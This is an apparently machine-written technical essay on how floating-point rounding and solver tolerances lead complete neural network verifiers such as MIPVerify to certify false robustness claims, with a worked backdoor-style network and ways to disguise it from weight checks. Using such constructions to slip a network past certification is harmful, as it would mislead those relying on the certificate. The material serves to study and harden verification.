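# How floating-point rounding error makes complete neural network verifiers certify false claims

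## Complete verifiers, floating-point numbers and what a proof is about

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set, not just the ones tested. It grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but which the network classifies differently. Attack programs search for such inputs, but an attack that finds none is weak evidence that there are none, because a better attack may still succeed. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that a property holds for all allowed inputs or returns a counterexample.

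Proofs of this kind are usually about real numbers. But the network and the verifier both run on computers, which use floating-point numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after nearly every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) and *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that this rounding can lead a complete verifier to issue a false certificate, which states that a property holds when a counterexample exists.

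### Robustness as a search for a violating input

Most of this work concerns robustness. A network is robust at radius r around an input if it assigns the same class to every input within distance r. For images, distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel, so a radius of 0.1 allows each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to change by up to 0.1.

A verifier checks a robustness claim by searching for a violation. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) formulates this as a search for an input x′ that lies within the radius, has legal pixel values, and gives some wrong class a higher score than the right one. If no x′ meets all these conditions, they are infeasible and the network is robust within that radius. A verifier can also minimise the margin, which is the right class's score minus the highest wrong-class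 score, over all allowed inputs. A positive minimum means the network is robust.

A verification problem must specify whether a tie counts as a violation. The 2017 paper uses a strict inequality, so a tie is not a violation. According to MIPVerify's *Core Operations*, however, the software's constraints accept a wrong class that is tied for the largest score. Exact ties are rare among real numbers, but rounding makes them more common because it can turn a very small negative margin into zero.

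Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define soundness and completeness in the standard way. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Completeness in this narrow sense is easy to achieve. An attack program that answers "robust" whenever its search finds no violating input is complete, because a true property has no violating input to find. Users want a complete verifier to be sound as well, and a false certificate is a failure of soundness.

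Tjeng and colleagues compared the methods on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A strong attack found violating inputs within radius 0.1 for 4.11% of the test images. An incomplete verifier works from an over-estimate of the network's possible outputs, so it must sometimes leave the question open. The best earlier one had shown only that the true figure was at most 5.82%. Their complete verifier found that it was 4.38%, with a counterexample for each of those images and a certificate for every other.

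### One neuron as linear constraints

That verifier, MIPVerify, produced most of the false certificates in the early literature. It expresses the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a set of linear constraints over variables, some of which must be whole numbers. It then passes the MILP to a solver, a general-purpose optimisation program such as the commercial Gurobi. Most of a network is already linear, except for the activation function, typically the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

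Take a neuron that reads two pixels p and q, each between 0 and 1, and computes x = 2p − 3q, then y = max(x, 0). Its input x can be no lower than −3 and no higher than 2. Add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and impose

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ 2a,  y ≤ x + 3(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y = 0, the second then forces x ≤ 0, and the fourth excludes nothing, because x + 3 is never negative. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y = x, the first then requires x ≥ 0, and the third excludes nothing, because x never exceeds 2. So the two settings of a reproduce the two branches of the ReLU exactly. For a general neuron, the lower bound l and upper bound u on its input replace −3 and 2.

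Several earlier verifiers used one constant M, at least as large as −l and u, in both places, which is why the encoding is usually called "big-M". Here M = 3 and M = 1,000 would both work. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) points out that the bounds must be valid, but that their tightness affects only the solving speed, not the encoding's correctness.

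A large M slows a MILP solver because it loosens the LP relaxation, the linear program that remains when the whole-number requirement is dropped. The solver starts with this relaxation because it can solve it quickly. If the relaxation is infeasible, so is the original problem. Otherwise, the solver fixes one of the binary variables at 0 and then at 1 and examines each case in turn. In the relaxation a may be a fraction, so at x = 0, where the true output is 0, the constraints above allow y to reach 1.2 (at a = 0.6). With M = 3 the limit is 1.5. With M = 1,000 it is 500, so the relaxation excludes almost nothing and the solver has to split case after case. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with a single M on one MNIST network, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

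All this holds in exact arithmetic. In practice, a solver accepts constraints and whole-number requirements as met even when they are slightly violated, so a large M can cause errors.

### Bounds, and neurons that cannot switch

The encoding needs l and u for every ReLU before the main search starts. If u is zero or less, the neuron always outputs zero and the verifier can replace it with a constant. If l is zero or more, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged and the verifier can drop it. Only the remaining neurons, which Tjeng and colleagues call unstable, need a binary variable.

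MIPVerify can find the bounds in three ways, and a small extension of the example shows how they differ. Suppose a second neuron in the same layer computes g = max(2p, 0). Its input is never negative, so g = 2p. A neuron in the next layer then receives v = y − g.

Interval arithmetic, the fastest method, uses only the ranges of the previous layer and not the fact that y and g depend on the same pixel. Both y and g lie between 0 and 2, so it bounds v between −2 and 2, and the neuron seems able to switch. The second method maximises v over the LP relaxation of everything that feeds into it, which gives a tighter upper bound of 1.2, but this is still positive. The third solves the full MILP. If a = 0 then v = −2p, and if a = 1 then v = −3q. Neither can be positive, so the upper bound is exactly 0, and the verifier removes the neuron.

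MIPVerify tries these methods from fastest to slowest and stops as soon as one settles the sign. The experiments in the 2017 paper used only the methods up to the LP. The released software, according to its guide, uses the MILP by default, with a limit of 20 seconds per solve. Stopping a solve early still gives a valid bound, though possibly a loose one, because the solver keeps a proven upper bound on the maximum throughout its run. Settling signs in advance greatly reduces the computation that remains. In an MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of about 312 per image remained unstable at radius 0.1. The worst-case running time is exponential in the number of unstable neurons, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes in a passage that still describes MIPVerify as "sound and complete".

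But each removal relies on a number computed with rounding. If the true maximum of a neuron's input is 1 and the solver returns 0, the verifier removes a neuron that can fire. The main search then runs on a problem that may no longer include the inputs that violate the property.

The MIPVerify guide gives the example of an image of a 7 for which the smallest change that makes the network classify it as a 9 is 0.046 per pixel. With the limit set at 0.03, Gurobi returns the status "infeasible or unbounded", and the guide treats this as proof that no such change exists within the limit. The user gets only the status code, with no derivation to check.

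### Rounding, absorption and order

A floating-point number is a signed string of binary digits, the significand, multiplied by a power of two. The IEEE 754 standard defines the common formats. Double precision, or binary64, uses one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significand; a leading 1 that the format does not store brings the precision to 53 binary digits. Single precision, or binary32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 stored significand bits, which gives 24 binary digits of precision. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow default to binary32, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), while Gurobi calculates in binary64. Converting weights from binary32 to binary64 is exact, but the solver's later calculations with them involve rounding.

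In the usual mode, a computer rounds each result to the nearest representable number, and if two are equally near, to the one with an even last digit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) sets out the standard model of the error, in which the computed result of an operation is the exact result times (1 + δ). Here |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u = 2^−p for a format with p binary digits, so u is about 1.1 × 10^−16 in binary64 and 6.0 × 10^−8 in binary32. Products very close to zero also carry a tiny absolute error, and the model excludes results too large for the format.

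Errors of that size are negligible in a single operation, but they can matter over several. For example, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right in binary64 gives 0 instead of 1. Just above 2^53 the representable numbers are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the tie rounds to 2^53. Subtracting 2^53 then leaves 0. Losing a small number by adding it to a much larger one is called absorption. If the terms are reordered as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the large numbers cancel first and the result is 1, which is correct.

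Every step satisfied the error model. The first addition had a relative error just under u and the subtraction had none, yet the final result is off by 100%, because rounding error scales with the numbers used in the calculation, even when the result is small. For a neuron that sums n products, Murray's bound on the error is (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition (plus the minute term for products near zero). With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and absolute values that add up to 10, the bound is roughly 0.0005 in binary32. An error that small changes a classification only if the margin is already tiny, but with terms near 2^53 the error can be large enough to change a classification with a large margin.

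Precision can change the result of a computation, just as the order of operations can. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64.

The software library usually determines the order of a network's additions, rather than the person who trains the network, and that order may change. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that results need not be bitwise identical across releases, platforms, or CPU and GPU, and that an input may give a slightly different output in a batch than it does alone. On recent Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch by default also runs convolutions, the main operation in image networks, in a mode that uses only the first 10 bits of each number's stored significand. Jia and Rinard had to treat five PyTorch implementations of convolution as separate candidates for what "the network" computes.

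### Three things a certificate might be about

"The network" can mean the real-arithmetic network, which is the function the weights define when every sum and product is exact. Trained weights are floating-point numbers with exact values, so a file with the weights and the architecture completely determines this function.

The executed network is the function that a given machine and library compute in floating point, with a particular precision and order of addition. A single set of weights has one real-arithmetic network but many executed ones. An executed network accepts only inputs that its number format can represent. Where the order of addition varies from run to run, Szász and colleagues treat the network's output as the set of all results that can occur, and count a property as true only if every result satisfies it.

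The solver works on a set of constraints rather than on the network itself, and their coefficients include the bounds l and u from earlier rounded computations. It rearranges the constraints by methods that are often proprietary, and it tolerates small violations of them. Zombori and colleagues stress that an outsider can hardly control the order in which it adds numbers. Jia and Rinard remark that a verifier built this way usually follows no well-defined specification of the network.

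"Robust at radius r" can therefore mean two things. For the real-arithmetic network, it means that every real-valued input within r receives the same class when the scores are exact. For an executed network, it means that every representable input within r receives the same class, for every output that the machine can produce. Neither claim implies the other, and showing that the solver's rounded problem is infeasible proves neither unless someone has bounded the difference.

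The sum above is enough to produce every combination. Let a neuron's output be 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, computed in binary64, and consider two properties that a verifier might certify.

| Certified property | Real-arithmetic network (output 1) | Executed from left to right (output 0) | Executed with the large terms first (output 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is below ½ | false | true | false |
| Output is above ½ | true | false | true |

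Suppose the solver loses the 1 and certifies the first property. The certificate is false of the real-arithmetic network. It is also false of the executed network if the deployed machine adds the large terms first. If the machine adds from left to right, the certificate happens to be true of the executed network. Now suppose a verifier that calculates exactly certifies the second property. This certificate is true of the real-arithmetic network but false of the network executed on the left-to-right machine.

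Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its certificates are always true of the real-arithmetic network, and practically sound if they are always true of the network as deployed. Murray identifies two corresponding sources of unsoundness, the certifier's own computation and the network's execution. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier, or rounding that always errs on the safe side, can remove the first but not the second. Szász and colleagues report that they often meet the mistaken belief that full precision would remove the second.

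Researchers disagree about which network a verifier should target. Zombori and colleagues consider the pursuit of exactness a step in the wrong direction, since nobody deploys the real-arithmetic network. That seems right for anyone who depends on the deployed system, but the computation that system performs is seldom fully specified. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that ONNX, the common exchange format for trained networks, lacks the implementation details needed to specify it. A proof about one machine may also no longer hold after the next library update.

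The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, has had to settle the matter by rule. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every submitted counterexample on a CPU through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. A counterexample whose input met the specification exactly but whose output missed it by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but only one that met the specification exactly in both input and output could count against another tool's proof. The competition therefore judged results by the network as ONNX Runtime executed it, although many of the competing tools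 implicitly reason about the network in real arithmetic. The organisers concede that for borderline cases no fixed program can give a verdict independent of the implementation. Under this rule, a tool with a correct proof about the real-arithmetic network can still lose 150 points to a counterexample that exists only in ONNX Runtime's arithmetic.

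## A one-input network that three solvers judged wrongly

The simplest network for which Zombori and colleagues obtained a false certificate has one input and six neurons. It puts the lower half of its input range in one class and the upper half in another, as readers can confirm by hand. MIPVerify, with each of three solvers, certified that the whole range belongs to a single class.

### The network in exact arithmetic

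The input x lies between 0 and 1. The unusual weights are set by two parameters, σ < −2 and ω ≥ 2^54 (about 1.8 × 10^16). Every neuron applies a ReLU. The table gives the formulas and their exact values at two inputs when σ = −3.

| Neuron | Formula | At x = 0.25 | At x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(x − 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | max(σA + 1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| K | max(0 + 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| C | max(ωB − ωK + 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
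| First output, y₁ | C | 1 | 0 |
| Second output, y₂ | max(1 − 2C, 0) | 0 | 1 |

A is 0 when x is at most 0.5 and equals x − 0.5 when x is larger. B is 1 while A is 0 and falls as A grows. Because σ is below −2, B reaches 0 before x reaches 1. K's input is always 0 and its bias is 1, so its output is constant.

C multiplies B and K by ω, subtracts one product from the other and adds a bias of 1. At x = 0.25, B and K are equal, so the two large products cancel and only the bias remains. At x = 0.75, B and K differ by 0.75. With ω = 2^54, the sum is about −1.35 × 10^16, which the ReLU turns into 0.

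The network assigns an input to the first class if y₁ ≥ y₂, which happens when C is at least 1/3, and to the second class otherwise. So 0.25 belongs to the first class and 0.75 to the second. The boundary is almost exactly at 0.5, because C falls from 1 to 0 over an interval that starts at 0.5 and is only 1/(|σ|ω) wide, or about 1.9 × 10^−17 for the values above. The binary64 numbers just above 0.5 are 1.1 × 10^−16 apart, so 0.5 is the only binary64 number in the interval.

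### How the 1 disappears

For every input up to 0.5, neuron C adds ω, −ω and 1. The exact sum is 1, but in binary64 the result depends on which two numbers the program adds first.

| Order of addition | ω = 2^53 | ω = 2^54 |
|---|---|---|
| ω and −ω first, then 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ω and 1 first, then −ω | 0 | 0 |
| −ω and 1 first, then ω | 1 | 0 |

When the program adds ω and 1 first, absorption loses the 1, as in the earlier example with 2^53. When it adds −ω and 1 first, the 1 is also lost if ω = 2^54. Representable numbers just below 2^54 are 2 apart, so 1 − 2^54 falls halfway between two of them and rounds to −2^54. Adding ω then gives 0. If ω = 2^53, this order gives the correct result, because the numbers just below 2^53 are 1 apart and 1 − 2^53 is exact. Zombori and colleagues therefore needed weights of at least 2^54, and they write that smaller weights do not guarantee the error.

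Suppose a solver adds the 1 too early. At x = 0.25 it then gets C = 0, so y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, which is the second class. For x above 0.5, the correct value of C is 0 anyway, so the result doesn't change. The solver therefore assigns no input in the range to the first class.

The rounding error changes the classification even of inputs that are not near a decision boundary. At x = 0.25, the first output should exceed the second by 1, but in the faulty calculation the second exceeds the first by 1. Accepting a certificate only when the winning class leads by a large margin would not catch this error, because with C stuck at 0 the second class appears to lead by 1 everywhere, which is as large a lead as it ever has in the correct network.

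Outsiders cannot easily see the order in which a commercial solver adds these terms, but an ordinary simplification would lose the 1. K always equals 1, so −ωK and the bias are both constants. A program that starts by merging constants computes 1 − ω, rounds it to −ω, and is left with ωB − ω, whose largest value is 0.

Using more digits would raise the threshold but not remove it. Some solvers support numbers of up to 256 bits, but Zombori (2025), in *Development and Application of Global Optimization Methods*, argues that this at best postpones the problem. A 256-bit format has 237 binary digits of precision, so a weight of 2^238 could cause the same loss. An ordinary binary64 file can store that weight exactly.

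### Why the certificate is false of both networks

Zombori and colleagues assume that the deployed network adds the bias last, so it computes ωB − ωK and then adds 1. For inputs up to 0.5, the large terms cancel exactly and C is correctly 1.

Above 0.5, B is less than 1. The largest binary64 number below 1 is 1 − 2^−53, and multiplying it by 2^54 gives 2^54 − 2. So ωB − ωK is at most −2, adding the bias makes it at most −1, and the ReLU returns 0. The executed C takes only the values 0 and 1, as Zombori also notes, and it switches between them at 0.5, so every binary64 input gets the same class from the executed network as from the network in real arithmetic.

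A certificate that every input in the range has the same class as 0.75 is therefore false for both networks, since 0.25 is a counterexample in each. The error arises entirely in the verifier's own calculation, and a verifier that calculated exactly would have found the counterexample. The verifier therefore can't be defended, as it could in the earlier example with 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, on the grounds that it proved something about a different network from the one in use.

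### The test with three solvers

MIPVerify accepts any solver supported by JuMP, a modelling package for the Julia programming language, so Zombori and colleagues could test the same encoding with Gurobi, CPLEX (IBM's commercial solver) and GLPK (an open-source solver).

The experiment used 500 values of σ, drawn at random between −15 and −2, and combined each with 17 values of ω, the powers of two from 2^54 to 2^70. This gave 8,500 networks, or 25,500 runs across the three solvers. Each run checked whether the input 0.75 has a counterexample within radius 1. Valid inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the search covered the whole range, and a counterexample always existed.

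All three solvers returned "infeasible" in every setting. Half of the inputs in the range were counterexamples, so testing ten random inputs would have found at least one about 99.9% of the time.

Although the three solvers came from different developers, their runs were far from independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be. All three calculate in floating point, and all three were used with MIPVerify's step for removing neurons that seem unable to switch. Zombori reports that this step often fixed C at zero before the main search began, although the true upper bound on C's input is 1. The main search then had to find an input for which y₁ = 0 is at least as large as y₂ = 1. No such input exists, so the solver correctly answered "infeasible", but for a network that differed from the original.

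However, better bounds alone would not have fixed the verifier. In later experiments, the removal step sometimes left C in place, and the solver still failed to find a counterexample.

Zombori and colleagues also tried the small network on three other complete verifiers, though they call these results preliminary and did no tuning.

- ReluVal, which splits the input range and bounds the output on each piece with a symbolic form of interval arithmetic, found the counterexample in every setting they tried.
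- Neurify, a faster successor of ReluVal that also solves linear programs, found counterexamples at smaller radii but missed them once the radius exceeded about 0.85. Those answers contradict each other, because any counterexample within a small radius also lies within a larger one.
- Nnenum, which tracks the set of values that each layer can produce, answered correctly for the original network at radius 0.1. It wrongly answered "safe" for a version with one more neuron, in which C was 1 only between about 0.475 and 0.5.

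So the weakness is not unique to MIPVerify. ReluVal succeeded, but after reading its code, Zombori and colleagues judged that someone could probably design an attack for it too, because it does not handle all of its own rounding reliably.

### The objection that the weights are conspicuous

Ordinary training does not produce a weight of 10^16, and a neuron whose input is always zero is also odd. Zombori and colleagues concede that anyone who looks at the network will spot the trick, and Zombori later calls parameters near 10^17 a "clear red flag". A certifying body could reject any network with a weight above some limit.

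To see how much such a limit would help, Zombori and colleagues spread the large weight over 20 or 50 additional layers, so that many moderate weights together had the effect of ω. They repeated the test with the same ranges of σ and ω. For every ω above 2^54, MIPVerify again missed the counterexample with all three solvers.

At exactly 2^54, MIPVerify judged between 92.3% and 98.7% of the networks wrongly with all three solvers, depending on the depth and the range of σ, with no clear trend in either. For each of the remaining networks, at least one solver found a counterexample. Some failures of the attack are unsurprising at this value, because 2^54 is the smallest power of two at which both of the bad orders lose the 1, and one of them loses it only because a tie rounds in the attacker's favor. At 2^55, neither order depends on a tie.

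A limit on individual weights is therefore not a sufficient check. The construction may still be detectable, and Zombori and colleagues expect an arms race between people who hide such structures and people who look for them. However many layers the weight passes through, the large numbers still combine at neuron C, whose input can be as low as about −1.8 × 10^16. A verifier that checked the range of each neuron as well as the weights would have evidence that its answer might be wrong. Zombori recommends that a verifier withhold its certificate whenever it detects such numerical problems, and accepts that it would then no longer be complete.

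A network that only reports whether a number exceeds one half has no use on its own, but an attacker can use it as a switch inside a larger network. Zombori and colleagues went on to build it into an image classifier.

### The assumption about the order of addition

The attack works only if the deployed machine adds the bias last. If the machine adds it earlier, C is 0 for every input when the network runs, just as in the solver's calculation. The network then puts the whole range in the second class, so the certificate is true of the network as executed, though still false of the network in real arithmetic.

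Zombori and colleagues do not consider the attack's dependence on the order of addition much of an obstacle. The person who submits a network for verification can often control how it runs in the actual application, and the verifier examines only the structure and the weights, which do not specify the order. They also conjecture, without proof, that an attacker could exploit any fixed order, or any fixed procedure for choosing one, in a similar way. Zombori adds some support by pointing out that although the attack fails on this network under other orders, a slightly larger network can force the order it needs. That is plausible because a library may rearrange the sum inside a neuron but has to finish it before the next layer can use the result.

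If the conjecture is right, a verifier would have to add terms in the exact order that the deployed machine uses or allow for every possible order, because choosing one standard order would not prevent false certifications. The additions can be grouped in only three ways for the three terms in neuron C, but in more than 34 million ways for ten terms, and even small image classifiers have neurons with hundreds of terms.

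## What a solver means by infeasible

Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all returned "infeasible" for the one-input network, although every input in the lower half of the range was a solution. MIPVerify bases its certificate on that status alone, so if the status is wrong, the certificate is wrong too.

In exact arithmetic, that reasoning would be a proof. When the constraints of a linear program have no solution, there are always multipliers, called a Farkas proof, that combine them into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. For a MILP, the solver's case splits form a tree. When a variable can take more than two values, one case keeps it at or below the whole number just under its value in the relaxation, and the other keeps it at or above the whole number just over that value. A branch ends in a leaf when its relaxation is infeasible, when it cannot improve on the best solution so far, or when the relaxation's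 solution already gives a whole number to every variable that needs one. The whole problem is infeasible if the relaxation is infeasible at every leaf, so wrongly declaring one leaf infeasible can be enough to lose the only solution.

A floating-point solver follows the same procedure with rounded numbers. In a Farkas proof the variables should cancel when the solver adds up the constraints, but rounding may leave a residue, such as 10^−12 times some variable. If that variable lies between 0 and 1, the residue is too small to undo a contradiction of size 1. But if its magnitude can reach 10^16, as it can for the input of neuron C, the residue may be as large as 10,000, and the contradiction no longer proves infeasibility. Eifler and Gleixner (2021), in *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming*, warn that such errors can accumulate into false claims of infeasibility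 and are difficult to analyse afterwards.

### The tolerances and their defaults

Rounding makes many correct solutions appear to violate a constraint slightly, so solvers accept small violations. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* lists three tolerances. IBM's *feasibility tolerance*, *integrality tolerance* and *optimality tolerance* pages list the same three for CPLEX, with the same defaults.

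| Tolerance | What the solver accepts | Default in Gurobi and CPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | a constraint or bound violated by no more than this amount | 10^−6 |
| Integrality | a whole-number variable no further than this from a whole number | 10^−5 |
| Optimality | a remaining chance to improve the objective by no more than this per unit of change in a variable | 10^−6 |

SCIP, an open-source academic solver, also has a default feasibility tolerance of 10^−6 (Hoen and Gleixner, *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, 2024). Gurobi's tolerances are absolute, so a violation of 10^−6 counts the same whether the quantities are near 1 or near 10^10.

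These allowances do not make "infeasible" a cautious answer. Gurobi does not guarantee that it returns "infeasible" only when no point satisfies the constraints even to within 10^−6. With that guarantee, the answer would ensure that no point satisfies them exactly. The solver may accept a slightly infeasible point that it comes across, but it does not search for one. According to the documentation, both "feasible" and "infeasible" are possible answers for the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10^−10, which contradict each other by less than the tolerance.

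Presolve, which simplifies the model before the solver's main search, can also effectively remove a variable's tolerance by fixing the variable at one of its bounds. According to Gurobi's manual, the solver may therefore report the same model as feasible with presolve off and infeasible with it on.

### How a tiny violation grows

In the big-M encoding of a ReLU, the constraint y ≤ Ma switches the neuron off when the binary variable a is 0, because the output y then can't be positive. Suppose M is 10^6 and the solver accepts any value within 10^−5 of an integer as that integer. It then accepts a = 0.0000099999 as 0, even though the constraint allows y to be almost 10. If the neuron's input is −5, its true output is 0, but the other constraints still let the solver use any output from 0 to almost 10.

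The leak shrinks in proportion to M. Gurobi does the same calculation for a general model and recommends replacing an M of 10^6 with 10^3 where possible, which reduces the leak to 0.01. With an M of 2, the bound from the earlier two-pixel example, the leak would be 0.00002. So the tight bounds that MIPVerify computes for speed also make its encoding more accurate, as long as the bounds are correct.

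Large weights amplify violations in the same way. In the one-input network, neuron B can never exceed 1, but a solver with a feasibility tolerance of 10^−6 may accept B = 1.000001. Neuron C multiplies B by ω = 2^54, so its input becomes about 1.8 × 10^10 instead of 1. If the solver instead sets B to 0.999999, C's input is about −1.8 × 10^10 and the ReLU returns 0, so the tolerance on B leaves even the sign of C's input undetermined.

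Spreading the weight over several layers doesn't help. Gurobi's manual shows a constraint with a coefficient of 10^6 rewritten as a chain of six constraints with coefficients of 10. A violation of 10^−6 at one end of the chain still becomes a violation of 1 at the other, and the manual calls the rewriting useless. Zombori and colleagues' disguised networks, which distribute ω over 20 or 50 layers, have the same structure.

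However, these leaks alone cannot explain why the solvers returned "infeasible". A tolerance only adds points that a solver may accept, and the one-input network already had many exact solutions.

### Points that the solver accepts by mistake

When a solver accepts a point that violates the constraints, the verifier receives a supposed counterexample and can check it by running the network on it. If the network classifies the point correctly, the counterexample is false.

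That check protects users from false counterexamples, but it doesn't establish that the network is robust. Suppose a verifier minimises the margin, and the solver accepts a false counterexample with a margin of −0.5. The solver then discards every branch where the margin cannot fall below −0.5, including one that holds a real counterexample with a margin of −0.2. It returns only the false counterexample. If the verifier rejects that point and declares the network robust, the certificate is false. The safe response is to report that robustness is undecided, or to continue the search.

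Hoen and Gleixner found solvers closing branches in this way. They call it a strong solution error when the solver accepts a false solution at a leaf whose branch may still contain a better one. On the problem ALU10_7, SCIP reported a minimum of 83, but an exact solver showed that no solution has a value below about 1.24 million.

The optimality tolerance can cause a false certificate directly, without any false counterexample to check. Suppose a solver minimises the margin over 784 pixels, each of which can move by 0.2, and ignores improvements of up to 10^−6 per unit for each pixel. In the worst case, it could stop about 0.00016 above the true minimum. A true minimum of −0.0001 could then appear as a small positive number, which the verifier would treat as proof of robustness. The same error in a bound calculation could make a neuron seem unable to fire. Jia and Rinard, who search for inputs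 with margins close to zero, allow 3 × 10^−6 for the verifier's numerical error, a figure they chose by experiment.

So a verifier can catch only some of the errors that loose tolerances produce. It can catch an error in the accepted point itself, but not errors from branches that the solver abandons because of that point, or from a minimum that the solver never quite reaches.

### Solutions that the solver loses

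False infeasibility is harder to detect because the solver returns no point that the user could check by running the network. The infeasible status also does not show which step went wrong.

A solver can report the same problem as feasible or infeasible depending on which variables it calculates. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, sets some variables to their bounds and calculates the others from the constraints. Only the calculated variables can violate their bounds, as IBM explains in a support note. Gurobi gives the example x + 10^8 y = −1, which is infeasible because neither variable may be negative. If the solver sets y to 0, it gets x = −1 and reports the problem as infeasible. If it sets x to 0, it gets y = −10^−8, which is within tolerance, and reports the problem as feasible.

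Scaling can make a solvable problem appear infeasible. Gurobi's manual takes a linear program with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables and randomly rescales the variables, which leaves the problem equivalent in exact arithmetic. With scaling factors of up to 1,000 or up to 10^7, Gurobi still finds the original optimum of about −4,497, though it gives more warnings as the factors grow. With factors of up to 10^8, it stops after a hundredth of a second and returns "infeasible or unbounded". The manual attributes this result to fixed tolerances and the changed geometry of the problem, and says it is not a bug. MIPVerify's guide treats the same status as proof that an image has no counterexample.

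The coefficients in that last run ranged from about 10^−13 to 10^15, whereas Gurobi recommends a range of at most six orders of magnitude. The attack network also far exceeds the recommended range, since its biases are 1 and its weights are at least 1.8 × 10^16.

SCIP reported "infeasible" for a problem that Hoen and Gleixner call AIM-200, although the problem has a solution and its true optimum is 200. They checked the decision at every leaf of SCIP's search tree by methods that rounding cannot invalidate, going as far as solving the relaxation again in exact arithmetic, and traced the false result to just one of the 7,414 leaves. When they rearranged the variables and constraints, SCIP built a tree with 9,534 leaves, again made one mistake, and again reported "infeasible".

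Such mistakes were rare. On 57 problems that are easy for floating-point solvers, about 40 of nearly 20 million leaves had errors of any kind, and on 50 numerically difficult problems, about 460 of 8.4 million did. Most of those errors did not involve false infeasibility. This is good evidence that solvers are reliable on ordinary problems, but a verifier may face networks designed to cause mistakes. Hoen and Gleixner also ran SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver, without the advanced presolve and other techniques that commercial solvers add, so their error rates exclude errors from some of the steps most likely to lose a solution unnoticed.

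### A failure with small whole numbers

Large coefficients are not necessary for a solver to fail. Neumaier and Shcherbina published a problem in 2004 with 20 whole-number variables, on which many leading MILP solvers of the time gave wrong answers. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs*, an entry in a modelling company's library of test problems, reproduces it. The task is to make x₂₀ as large as possible subject to

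7x₁ − x₂ ≥ 5,

−6xᵢ₋₁ + 7xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ ≥ 7 for even i and ≥ −7 for odd i, with i from 2 to 19,

−6x₁₈ − 17x₁₉ + 3x₂₀ ≥ −23.

The first 13 variables must lie between 0 and 10, and the other seven between 0 and 1,000,000. The only solution alternates between 1 and 2, starting with x₁ = 1. It satisfies all 20 constraints with equality, so a presolve step or bound that cuts off slightly too much can remove it.

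The difficulty arises because the constraints amplify small changes along the chain. If x₁ exceeds 1 by t, then x₂ can exceed 2 by 7t, x₃ can exceed 1 by 43t, and each further excess can be about six times the last. At x₂₀ the factor is about 7 × 10^14. In the LP relaxation, where variables may be fractions, x₁ needs to be only 1.0000000014 for x₂₀ to reach 1,000,000. This is impossible when the variables must be whole numbers, because x₁ would have to be at least 2, which would force x₁₃ above two billion.

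A solver with the default integrality tolerance, though, treats 1.0000000014 as a whole number. In the relaxed solution where x₁ has that value, the first five variables are all within the tolerance. Requiring x₆ ≤ 2 would resolve the problem in exact arithmetic, but if the solver accepts x₆ = 2.000001, x₂₀ can still vary by about 78,000.

GAMS notes that most solvers fail when the upper bounds are large and that tighter bounds help. That judgement dates from about 2003 and is weak evidence of how current solvers would do. Like the disguised networks, though, the problem doesn't need large numbers. Its largest coefficient is 17, yet 20 steps turn a change in the ninth decimal place into a change of a million. Neumaier and Shcherbina also proposed a way to calculate bounds that rounding cannot invalidate.

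### What the 2021 experiments show about the cause

Zombori and colleagues attribute their false certificates to absorption, with the solver adding the bias to a large number before the large terms cancel. They directly observed the status that Gurobi 9.0.2, CPLEX 12.10 and GLPK 4.64 returned for networks with known counterexamples. The order of addition is an inference, because they report no trace of the sums inside any of the three solvers.

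This explanation is well supported. The failure occurred for all 500 values of σ, which suggests a systematic cause rather than an unlucky rounding in one network. The few cases in which a disguised network did not fool all three solvers, all at ω = 2^54, fit this explanation. The frequent removal of C before the main search also fits, because losing the 1 would reduce the upper bound on C's input to exactly zero.

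But other kinds of rounding could produce the same answer. Suppose a solver calculated B as 1 − 2^−53, one unit too low in the last digit. With ω = 2^54, C's input would then be −1, 0 or −2, depending on the order of addition, and the ReLU would return 0 in every case. Scaling could also produce this answer. Dividing the constraint for C by 2^54 would not recover the lost 1, since 1 + 2^−54 also rounds to 1, and it would leave C with a coefficient of about 5.6 × 10^−17. Gurobi treats any constraint coefficient below 10^−13 as zero, so if it applied that rule after this scaling, C would disappear from its own constraint.

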